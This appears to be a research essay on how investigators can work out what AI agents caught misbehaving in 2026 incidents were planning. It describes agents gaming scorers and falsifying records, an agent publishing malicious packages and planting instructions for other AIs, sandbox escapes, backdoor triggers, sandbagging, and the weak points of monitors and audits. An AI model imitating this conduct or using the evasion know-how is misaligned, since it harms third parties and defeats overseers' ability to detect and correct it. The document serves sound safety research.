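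A model's reason for dropping a plan helps predict whether the plan will return. The agent in the first row had proposed the scripts to the others. Wijk and colleagues report that it estimated the chance of ruining its own result at more than 10%, and perhaps above 20%, but expected the tampering to help in fewer than 5% of cases. It deleted its script minutes before submitting. Its reasoning included no objection to tampering itself, so the same model might well go ahead on a task where the risk was 1%. Investigators could check this by replaying the decision after telling the agent that the script can't affect its result.

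A failed attempt is as strong a sign of a model's disposition as a successful one, because the failure reflects only the model's ability or other people's precautions. In its tests of Mythos 5, AISI found that an agent had sent real people messages and files meant to make them or their AI coding tools run malicious code. The agent also planted instructions where it thought other AI systems might follow them. These attempts failed, but a more capable model with the same disposition might succeed.

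Some cases are hard to classify. After someone publicly challenged its code, the AISI agent considered adopting a new identity to continue. AISI ended every run within an hour of discovering the incident, so investigators would have to check whether the agent had rejected the idea or lost the chance to act on it.

### Where a plan exists between runs

An instance of a model ends with its run, so it can't remember a plan and return to it later, as an interrupted person can. The next instance starts with only what its software provides. A plan can therefore survive between runs either as text or code that an instance left behind, or as a disposition that leads new instances to form the plan again.

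Written plans can outlast the agents that made them. The OpenAI agent that founded the message board passed its research notes to a successor, and later agents in AISI's tests followed instructions for reusing another agent's accounts. OpenAI's test environments sometimes reset, which returned an agent's memory to an earlier state but left its messages on the board, and some agents apparently saved notes there for that reason. Code can also carry out part of a plan after the agent that wrote it has stopped, as the scripts that reported on the scorer did. Investigators therefore need to look for leftover files, accounts and running programs as well as statements of intent.

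If the plan is only a disposition of the model, there is nothing to delete. To find out whether the plan depends on the notes or on the model's disposition, investigators can put fresh instances in the same situation, some with the notes and some without. If 60% pursue the plan with the notes and 2% without them, deleting the notes would remove most of the risk, but it would achieve little if the figures were 60% and 55%. OpenAI unintentionally ran a rough version of this test when it wiped the message board on July 6, and new agents were posting messages again two days later.

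### Unfinished projects in the caught episodes

Within hours of founding the main board, the OpenAI agents had worked out how to calculate the answers to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues point out that simply submitting these answers would have earned full marks. But the agents wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the answers, so they tried to make it look as though they had earned them and to remove evidence that they had already seen them.

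They pursued three projects, which the investigators believe accounted for most of the activity on the board from the evening of July 9 until the attack on Hugging Face began. The first was to replace the programs they had to break into with easier versions. They built many of these and stored copies, but never got the test to use one. The second was to falsify their records. They learned to fake new entries but found no way to rewrite old ones. The third was to interfere with the scorer itself, but they got little further than learning part of the command that started it.

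The agents also had a working method for faking entries, but the investigators never saw them use it for its intended purpose. When one agent asked whether faked entries could make an answer look legitimate, the agent that had developed the method said they could, but advised against trying yet because a failed attempt could spoil the other agent's chances. The falsified entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests, so these agents may have been preparing a larger deception.

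The evidence doesn't show that the agents had given up by July 13. Many had stopped suddenly the day before, probably because of something outside their runs, and so never submitted their work. On July 13, agents gained administrator access to the software store. Wijk and colleagues understand that this would have made it straightforward for the agents to supply the easier programs, the step they had failed at until then. Wijk and colleagues also can't rule out that agents rewrote old records after July 13, when they broke into more of OpenAI's systems.

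In Anthropic's most serious incident, the plan was further along. Mythos 5 had already published three versions of its malicious package. One of the systems that installed it leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. According to Anthropic, the model spent roughly the last 200 of its 1,881 actions on another malicious package, until the session timed out.

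Mythos 5 may have understood the risk better the second time. When researchers questioned it around the first publication, it almost never admitted that harm was possible, but it did in about 30% to 40% of answers during most of the work on the additional package. These answers depend heavily on context, but they make it harder to excuse the second attempt as a misunderstanding. Anthropic has not reported replays that continue the session past its end. Such replays would show how often the model publishes the package and what it does with any new access.

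### Replays as a search for other branches

A transcript records only one of the paths a run could have taken. Investigators can replay the run from an earlier step to see what else the model might have done. The recorded path may be unusual, as it was when Anthropic's research model called off its attack. To find plans the model never carried out, investigators would let the replays run longer than the original and look for any harmful action, not just the one they already know about.

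If a harmful action has probability *p* in each replay, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent replays is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

When *p* is 1% and *n* is 300, the chance of seeing at least one such action is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If investigators see none in 300 replays, they can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3/*n*, so ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 replays.

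When a plan develops in stages, investigators can search for it more efficiently by looking for one stage at a time. Suppose a plan requires three choices, each with a 10% chance, so that one replay in 1,000 contains all three. Ninety replays from the start would find it about 9% of the time. Investigators could instead run 30 replays from the start, pick one in which the model made the first choice, run 30 more from that point, and then do the same for the second choice. This would find the plan about 88% of the time with the same number of replays, provided the investigators recognise the early choices as steps towards harm.

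These calculations describe the model's behaviour from one starting point, so 300 replays from there are not 300 independent tests of its general behaviour. Suppose a model follows a harmful plan half the time in 2% of situations and never in the others. Its overall rate is 1%, but 300 replays could easily miss the behaviour if they cover only a few situations.

| Situations tested | Replays of each | Chance of never seeing the plan |
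|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 98% |
| 10 | 30 | 82% |
| 30 | 10 | 55% |
| 100 | 3 | 17% |
| 300 | 1 | 5% |

For this purpose, ten points in one transcript are less informative than ten separate tasks, because the points share the same instructions and much of their history. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that even ordinary rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

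### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see

A developer can't run as many tests as its users will run tasks, so researchers have looked for ways to extrapolate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the probability that each prompt produces a harmful response, even if no sampled response was harmful. They then study how the highest probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases. For each probability *p*, they calculate a score,

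ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare such scores are.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of producing harm, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. Between these two, −ln *p* falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If this trend continues, −ln *p* falls by another third each time prompts become ten times rarer. One prompt in 10,000 would then have at least a 4.6% chance, and one in 100,000 at least a 13% chance.

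Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000. In 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information, they came within a factor of ten of the true value. In a wider set of tests, their forecasts of the highest probability were too low about a third of the time. They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 sets of standing instructions and asked multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. When no instructions in the smaller sample had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, the forecasts were off by 14 percentage points on average.

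Choosing between two written answers is very different from carrying out a long attack, so this is weak evidence that the method would work on agents. The forecasts also assume that future prompts will come from the same mix as the tested ones. That assumption would have failed in Anthropic's case, because its earlier tests had never combined the conditions Mythos 5 faced in the incident. Extrapolating from those tests could not be expected to show how Mythos 5 would behave under that combination.

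Angell and colleagues address a narrower problem, which is estimating a very small probability for one prompt. They add a pattern to the model's activations that makes harmful answers more common, then correct for having done so. If *q*(*x*) is the probability that the altered model writes answer *x*, and *p*(*x*) is the original model's probability, they estimate the original rate of harm from *k* answers as

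(1/*k*) Σ *h*(*x*) *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

where *h*(*x*) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer half the time and is 5,000 times as likely as the original to write each such answer. In 500 samples, about 250 harmful answers would each count as 1/5,000, giving an estimated rate of one in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would show no harm about 95% of the time.

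Angell and colleagues report that they estimated probabilities of about this size from 500 samples, and matched the accuracy of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With direct sampling, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when each was tried once, but gave at least one to 74% when each was tried 10,000 times.

The method will probably be harder to use on long agent runs. The ratio *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) is a product of per-token ratios, so with long transcripts, a few samples could have weights large enough to dominate the estimate. Investigators could more easily apply it to a single decision, such as whether Mythos 5 publishes its package.

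### Finding where a model stops

Investigators can test whether a model would do something worse by varying the severity of the harm and the opportunity for it separately. They might keep the task the same but change the available shortcut from reading someone's private records to altering them, then to deleting them. Next they would fix the type of harm and vary how easy and useful it is. A model that never deletes records has a firmer limit than one that refuses only when deletion would not help it.

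Investigators often can't tell whether a model would take a severe option, because that option was useless in the original episode. AISI reports that no agent tried to break out of its closed-off test environment, but AISI had already given the agents internet access, so they had little need to escape. When Mythos 5 had a reason to escape in Anthropic's sandbox tests, it tried to in more than half of runs.

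The same problem affects the one OpenAI agent that decided against deleting or rebooting Hugging Face's machines. It cited the ethical risk but also noted that the step was not part of its task, so its decision doesn't show what it would have done if destroying the machines had been the only way to pass. METR's agreement with OpenAI left that question out of scope.

A suitable test would recreate the attack with simulated systems and make success depend on increasingly severe acts, such as destroying a stranger's data or deceiving a person. Some runs would start directly at each level of severity. Others would start with minor violations and escalate, because Claude models became less responsive to limits as they continued a course of action. A model might refuse to delete a database at the start of a run but delete it after fifty smaller intrusions.

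Asking the model where it would stop is a poor substitute for these tests, as the contradictory answers from Anthropic's research model showed.

### Searching for hidden triggers

A model may behave well in every test because none contains the cue that would prompt it to do harm. Researchers study this by deliberately training models to respond to such cues. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that does its work normally but also sends out credentials when the system date is in 2026. A filter can't remove such an ordinary cue from the agent's instructions without knowing what to look for. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that such models can pass standard safety tests. Earlier experiments found that the harmful behaviour could survive safety training.

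Microsoft has built a scanner that tries to recover the cue from the model itself. It looks for training examples the model has memorised, picks out recurring pieces of text, and ranks them by how they affect the model's outputs and attention. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed response to a cue, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner also recovered a working cue for most of the six models whose cue led them to write insecure code, which varies more than a fixed response.

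The largest model in these tests had 14 billion parameters, and the scanner mainly looks for fixed cues. In the 2026 incidents, the condition was that the task was impossible and nothing seemed to forbid another route, which can describe many situations that have no words in common. Nobody is known to have planted examples of the behaviour in those models' training data, so the scanner may have no memorised example to recover.

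Other methods don't require investigators to recover the exact cue. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes linear probes that detect when a model is about to switch to its harmful behaviour. Given one case where the model is about to switch and one where it isn't, the probes score the first higher more than 99% of the time. Some probes worked without any examples of the cue. But a probe can detect the switch only when the cue is present, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to clearing a model that has behaved well in tests.

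A search can also come close to a cue without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model that repeated a hateful phrase whenever a prompt began with a particular marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases about deployment first, but none of them triggered the behaviour. An investigator who tried only those phrases could wrongly clear the model, so it would be better to test many variations of them.

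Some reported detectors solve an easier problem. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) tested its detector on 40 responses from one model, half of them produced with a cue the researchers already knew. Such a test can show whether the detector recognises the changed behaviour, but not whether it could find an unknown cue.

Developers may be able to weaken a hidden behaviour without finding the cue that triggers it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a form of training that, without using the cue, improved removal in the models tested. Such training could make a model safer but leave investigators unsure what it would have done, so they should save a copy of the model first.

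### Plans that investigators create

Investigators who search hard enough may produce a plan that the model would never have formed on its own. Jones and colleagues warn that optimising a test to find a behaviour can turn up cases too rare to occur in practice. Such a search can also miss real cases by looking in the wrong place. The same concern applies to Anthropic's recreated tests, in which an auditor tries to draw out misbehaviour.

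The concern is strongest when investigators supply part of the plan. If they ask a model what it was going to do next, it may make up an answer, since a fresh copy remembers no intentions beyond those in the transcript. Letting the run continue without asking a question is less suggestive. Investigators can also apply the same procedure to models with no known incident. If those models produce the plan just as often, the procedure may be creating it, or the disposition may be widespread. Repeating the comparison with less suggestive prompts would help distinguish these explanations.

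Elicited behaviour still matters if the conditions that produce it could arise in real use. As with the trigger in Anthropic's incidents, the amount of harm depends on how often those conditions occur. Suppose a condition leads to harm half the time, and a developer has ten million runs a year. The developer should expect five harmful runs a year if the condition arises in one run in a million, and none if it arises in one in a trillion. Investigators can estimate how often the condition arises by searching old transcripts for it, including transcripts of runs in which nothing went wrong.

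However, the past frequency of a condition is a poor guide if someone can create it on purpose. Agents on the OpenAI message board pressed reluctant peers to take risks, so an investigator's persuasive message may resemble one an agent would receive in use. A plan that appears after such a message is more worrying than one that appears only when researchers rewrite the model's reasoning or alter its activations, because few outsiders could do either.

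## How the methods perform when the hidden aim is known

Investigators of a real incident can never check their conclusions against a known answer. When Anthropic found no goal in its models beyond the assigned task, nobody could say how likely its search was to find such a goal if one existed. Auditing games can measure that likelihood. One group trains a hidden aim into a model, a second group investigates without knowing the aim, and the organisers compare the findings with the actual aim.

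Anthropic ran an early game of this kind in 2025. Its researchers trained a language model to exploit the system that scored its answers and to hide that it did so, then had four teams investigate it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found the aim. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only converse with it. One technique from the study was to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. This may reveal something the model has learned to hide when it answers as the assistant.

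Three of the four teams succeeded, but with so few teams the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%, and all four examined the same model. People also can't repeat the game, because they know the answer afterwards. Researchers therefore gave the same model to AI agents, which start each run with no memory of earlier ones.

### AuditBench and automated investigators

Sheshadri and colleagues extended this approach to 56 models. They trained each of 14 behaviours into four copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. The behaviours included flattering users, quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and faking solutions to impossible programming problems.

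Half the copies had learned the behaviour from example conversations in which the assistant displayed it, and the other half from 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the model had supposedly displayed it. Many of the copies confessed when asked, so the researchers trained all of them not to. The milder version of this training gave a copy evasive answers to imitate, and the stronger version also penalised its original confessions.

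The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It questioned a target until it had written 25,000 tokens, then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers did 16 runs for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper AI writing many prompts | 58.0% |
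| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper AI | 53.2% |
| Prefilling the model's replies, with a helper AI | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of test conversations from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Altering the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all *black-box* methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. Without the helper, they added nothing. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could have the model continue raw text, the agent never tried it. A tool that works well in a demonstration may therefore contribute little to an investigation, because someone still has to use it persistently and recognise what it reveals.

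*White-box* tools, which read or alter activations, did worse. On document-trained models with the milder training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations, and where the training against confession was stronger, the agent did slightly better without them. Trying to make the models more honest hurt performance most, because the altered models often confessed to misalignment they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

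How a model had learned its behaviour mattered at least as much as the tool. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had been trained on documents and had milder training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had been trained on conversations and had stronger training against confessing. In that group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve lowered the success rate.

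The best single result, 86.6%, came from having the easiest group of models continue raw text. But those models had been trained on thousands of documents that explicitly described their behaviour, so they may have been repeating that text. No such documents would exist for a disposition that arose by accident in RL. The 22.2% result is therefore a safer guide to how the methods would perform on a model caught in a harmful attempt, although nobody has measured either rate on such a model.

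The difference matters when an investigation finds nothing. Suppose investigators initially think there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden aim. Ignoring false alarms, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 3% if the search detects 86.6% of such aims, but only to about 16% if it detects 22.2%.

Repeating a search may not help much either. Ten runs would find the behaviour about 92% of the time if each had an independent 22.2% chance of success, but they would be no better than one if the agent always found some behaviours and never found the others. The results look a good deal like the second case. With chat alone, the agent identified models that withheld information from people who might harm animals in 60 of 64 runs, but it identified a document-trained model that was biased against AI regulation in only one of 16.

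For that second model, changing the tool helped far more than another attempt would have. A sparse autoencoder found features related to AI governance. The agent then began asking about AI policy, and the success rate rose to eight in 16. Three other tools raised it to 14 or 15 in 16.

These rates are probably out of date. The best models at the end of 2026 are much stronger investigators than Haiku 4.5, but they would also be much better at hiding something than Llama 3.3.

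### The game of deliberate underperformance

A developer that wants to know how much more harm a caught model could have done will test its abilities. If the model deliberately does badly on these tests, which researchers call *sandbagging*, the developer could think it was incapable of a more harmful plan.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game that AISI organised to test whether investigators can detect sandbagging. One team prepared five models. Two of them did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the organisers prove that the models had the ability. The other three were benign, but the team could give its models distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A second team of three or four people had to say which models were sandbagging.

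In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours and could do anything except train the models. They judged one of the five correctly, missing a sandbagger and accusing all three benign models. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They found the sandbagger they had missed, but still judged only two of the five correctly, the same score they would have got by accusing every model without examining any.

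Reading transcripts and varying the prompts failed here, though they had mostly worked in a trial game with simpler models. The sandbaggers had learned to imitate a weaker model, so their wrong answers looked like honest mistakes. Linear probes did better, correctly indicating deception in one sandbagger across many tests. But the distracting habits also triggered the probes in benign models, and the investigators found the scores hard to trust.

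Further training worked best. Training the models on one correct worked example from a test was enough to restore the sandbaggers' full performance. It sometimes improved benign models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at identifying the sandbaggers. Training on examples from other tests did not work, and neither did training the models not to refuse.

Black-box methods did best in AuditBench and badly here, probably because the models were hiding different kinds of things. Many of the AuditBench behaviours appear in a model's replies if the investigator finds the right subject, whereas a sandbagging model's replies contain only the mistakes a weaker model would make. A caught model could be hiding either kind of thing, so a method's success at finding one is weak evidence that it would find the other.

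AISI's game also tested for false accusations, which AuditBench did not. Every AuditBench model had something to find, and nine wrong guesses carried no penalty if the tenth was right. In the first phase of the game, the investigators accused half of the sandbaggers and all of the benign models, so on those numbers an accusation was slight evidence that a model was benign. Five models are far too few to estimate a false-accusation rate, and Taylor and colleagues don't offer one. But someone investigating a real incident would need to know how often the same procedure would accuse a harmless model.

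### From a planted aim to a caught model

Investigators of a real incident have an advantage over the players in these games because they have seen the model misbehave at least once. In AuditBench, the agent often struggled to form the right hypothesis. For one model that faked programming solutions, a tool picked out features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles and code. A single transcript of a faked solution would have given it a specific hypothesis to test.

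But the episode can also narrow the search too much. Petri's summaries had this effect on the AuditBench agent. Agents that read them questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and half of them used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. They got better at finding models that gave in to users, succeeding in 41 of 64 runs compared with 17, but their successes with the animal welfare models fell from 60 runs to 37. Investigators who have just read about a break-in may likewise search hard for other break-ins and miss signs that the model also slants its research results. One remedy is to have the model audited by a second team that hasn't been told about the incident.

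Planted aims may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training like theirs changes a small, readable part of a model, while a disposition that builds up over a long training run may be more spread out. A planted aim also has a known correct description that fits in one sentence. Mythos 5's habit of explaining away evidence that it was on the real internet, by contrast, is a matter of degree and depends on the task. Two competent teams could describe it differently, and there would be no known answer to check them against.

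In one respect, planted aims may be harder to find than aims that arise by accident. AISI's builders trained the underperformance directly into their models, so the models never had to reason about it and their chain of thought contained nothing incriminating. Taylor and colleagues consider this representative of what a malicious developer would do, but think models that learn to sandbag without anyone intending it could be easier to catch. The 2026 incidents support this view, since most of the evidence about motive came from the chain of thought.

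A better test would use a model whose misbehaviour arose from ordinary training but whose history the organisers know. Anthropic already has one, the variant of Opus 4.8 that it trained on exploitable environments. If Anthropic gave outside teams this variant and several unaltered models, and told them only about one bad episode, the exercise would closely resemble a real investigation. Anthropic has not reported such a trial.

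OpenAI audits its real models with AI agents that have large amounts of computing power. According to *How we measure alignment*, the agents change a task or its surroundings, watch what the model does, and adapt their next attempt. They have caught models using other people's credentials, trying to leave a sandbox to recover lost data, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. Automated auditors can therefore find misbehaviour nobody planted, but these audits, unlike the games, don't measure how much the auditors missed.

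A capable model may also recognise an investigation. OpenAI reports that stronger models are better at noticing inconsistent tool results, synthetic data, and obstacles that seem designed to test them, so a test that convinced one generation may not convince the next. The effect on behaviour is harder to predict. In one OpenAI study, the models that reasoned most about what a test was for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so their test results made them look worse than they were. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for ranking them.

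This is reassuring about models that treat a test as a puzzle and misjudge its purpose. We should expect the opposite from a hostile model, which would try to look good when watched.

### If the model is hostile

The evidence from the summer of 2026 suggests that the models were reckless rather than hostile, but a developer can't assume that the next model it catches will be too. If that model has an aim to protect, knows roughly how investigators work, and can plan as well as they can, the methods differ in how much they depend on its cooperation.

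Records kept by systems that the model could not reach are the safest evidence, because its motives cannot affect them. But it is hard to be sure that a system was out of its reach. Even the logs that Hugging Face kept are open to some doubt, because the OpenAI agents had controlled some of its servers. Investigators have to establish who could have changed each record before they rely on it.

An admission of wrongdoing in the chain of thought is still strong evidence, but if the model expects people to read its reasoning, the lack of an admission is very weak evidence that it did nothing wrong. The best reason to keep reading the chain of thought is that a model may be unable to plan a long, complicated attack without writing some of the plan down. This reason becomes weaker as models learn to do more without writing.

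Asking the model about its aims is the easiest method to defeat. The AuditBench models rarely confessed after training, even though they were much less capable than a current model. Chat alone still identified the behaviour in over a third of runs, mainly because some models showed it in ordinary conversation. Investigators should use questions to give the model chances to misbehave or contradict itself, and give its denials almost no weight.

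A model can't easily fool a replay of a single step from an unedited transcript, because it sees the same text as in the original run and has no way to tell the two apart. If it behaves well whenever it might be in a replay, it must also behave well when the opportunity is real, and so gives up the attack. Replays with edited transcripts or invented tool results lack this protection. Bad behaviour in a long simulated replay is still strong evidence, but good behaviour is weak evidence if the model is hostile.

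The main argument for interpretability is that a model has had more practice at choosing its words than at controlling its activations. AISI's game offers some evidence for this, since a probe detected deception in a sandbagger while reading transcripts mostly misled the investigators. But the builders could still confuse the probes. In AuditBench, white-box tools did worse on models trained more strongly against confession, even though that training targeted only what the models said. Some tools that describe activations in words, such as Anthropic's, start as a copy of the suspect model, so investigators would also have to check that the copy had not inherited a reason to leave things out.

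Further training has the best record against models that deliberately underperform, because it works without their cooperation. But Taylor and colleagues warn that models trained to underperform unless given a password may respond to it more easily than models that underperform for reasons of their own. The method also needs a correct answer to demonstrate. An investigator can show a model how to solve a chemistry problem, but has no equivalent example that would make it reveal what it wants. Training can therefore help establish a hostile model's capabilities, but not what it would have chosen to do with them.

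If investigators assume a model is hostile and treat every clean result as proof of concealment, no evidence could clear it, and they will end up accusing benign models, as AISI's investigators did with all of theirs. They can guard against this by deciding beforehand which results would count in the model's favour, and by putting a model they have good reason to trust through the same procedure without telling the analysts which is which.

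### METR's review of Anthropic's methods

Anthropic relies on several of these methods when it tells the public how dangerous its models are. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers Mythos 5 among other models, claims that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The company gives four reasons: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the way it trained these models, and the results of its alignment assessment. Anthropic says each reason alone makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

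The stronger overall claim depends on the four reasons being at least partly independent. Suppose each of them alone would cut the odds of hidden misalignment to a third of their starting value. If they are independent, a starting probability of 20% falls to about 0.3%. If one shared cause would let a well-hidden aim escape all four, the probability falls only to about 8%. Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem in the report's limitations, which say that models may be aware of tests more often than it believes.

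In October, three METR researchers assessed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was probably low as of July, but their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based partly on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version.

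This was a judgement about an argument, not a measurement. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but it made no redactions. METR says it changed none of its own conclusions while Anthropic checked the text.

Earlier events give some support to the doubt about detection. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, on Opus 4.6, and raised concerns about the model's awareness of tests and about misbehaviour that the company's assessment had missed. An early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, but Anthropic did not discover this until August. The break-in was far from catastrophic, so it does not contradict the low estimate of catastrophic risk, but it does show that serious misbehaviour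 could go unnoticed for seven months.

A low estimate that rests on limited capability must also be redone for each stronger model. It doesn't help a developer much with a model they have just caught, because the developer wants to know what the model would do if it could.

METR's criticism applies to more than one company. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who also worked on the OpenAI investigation, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra adds that when a company reports good scores on alignment benchmarks, outsiders can't easily tell whether training just taught the model to game the benchmarks. Auditing games could have the same problem if developers train their models on them.

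Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to the October review. In November, its co-founder Sam McCandlish responded to a separate METR report on the pace of the company's research. He agreed with many of that report's conclusions and argued that reviewers form a clearer picture when they have more access. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

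METR expects different terms for its future reviews, and wider access would allow a direct test of its doubt. Anthropic could plant hidden aims in several copies of a current Claude model and mix them with unaltered copies. METR would keep the answers while Anthropic's assessment staff examined every copy without knowing which had been altered. The next risk report could then state the share of planted aims the staff missed and the number of unaltered copies they wrongly flagged, two figures that the August report needed.
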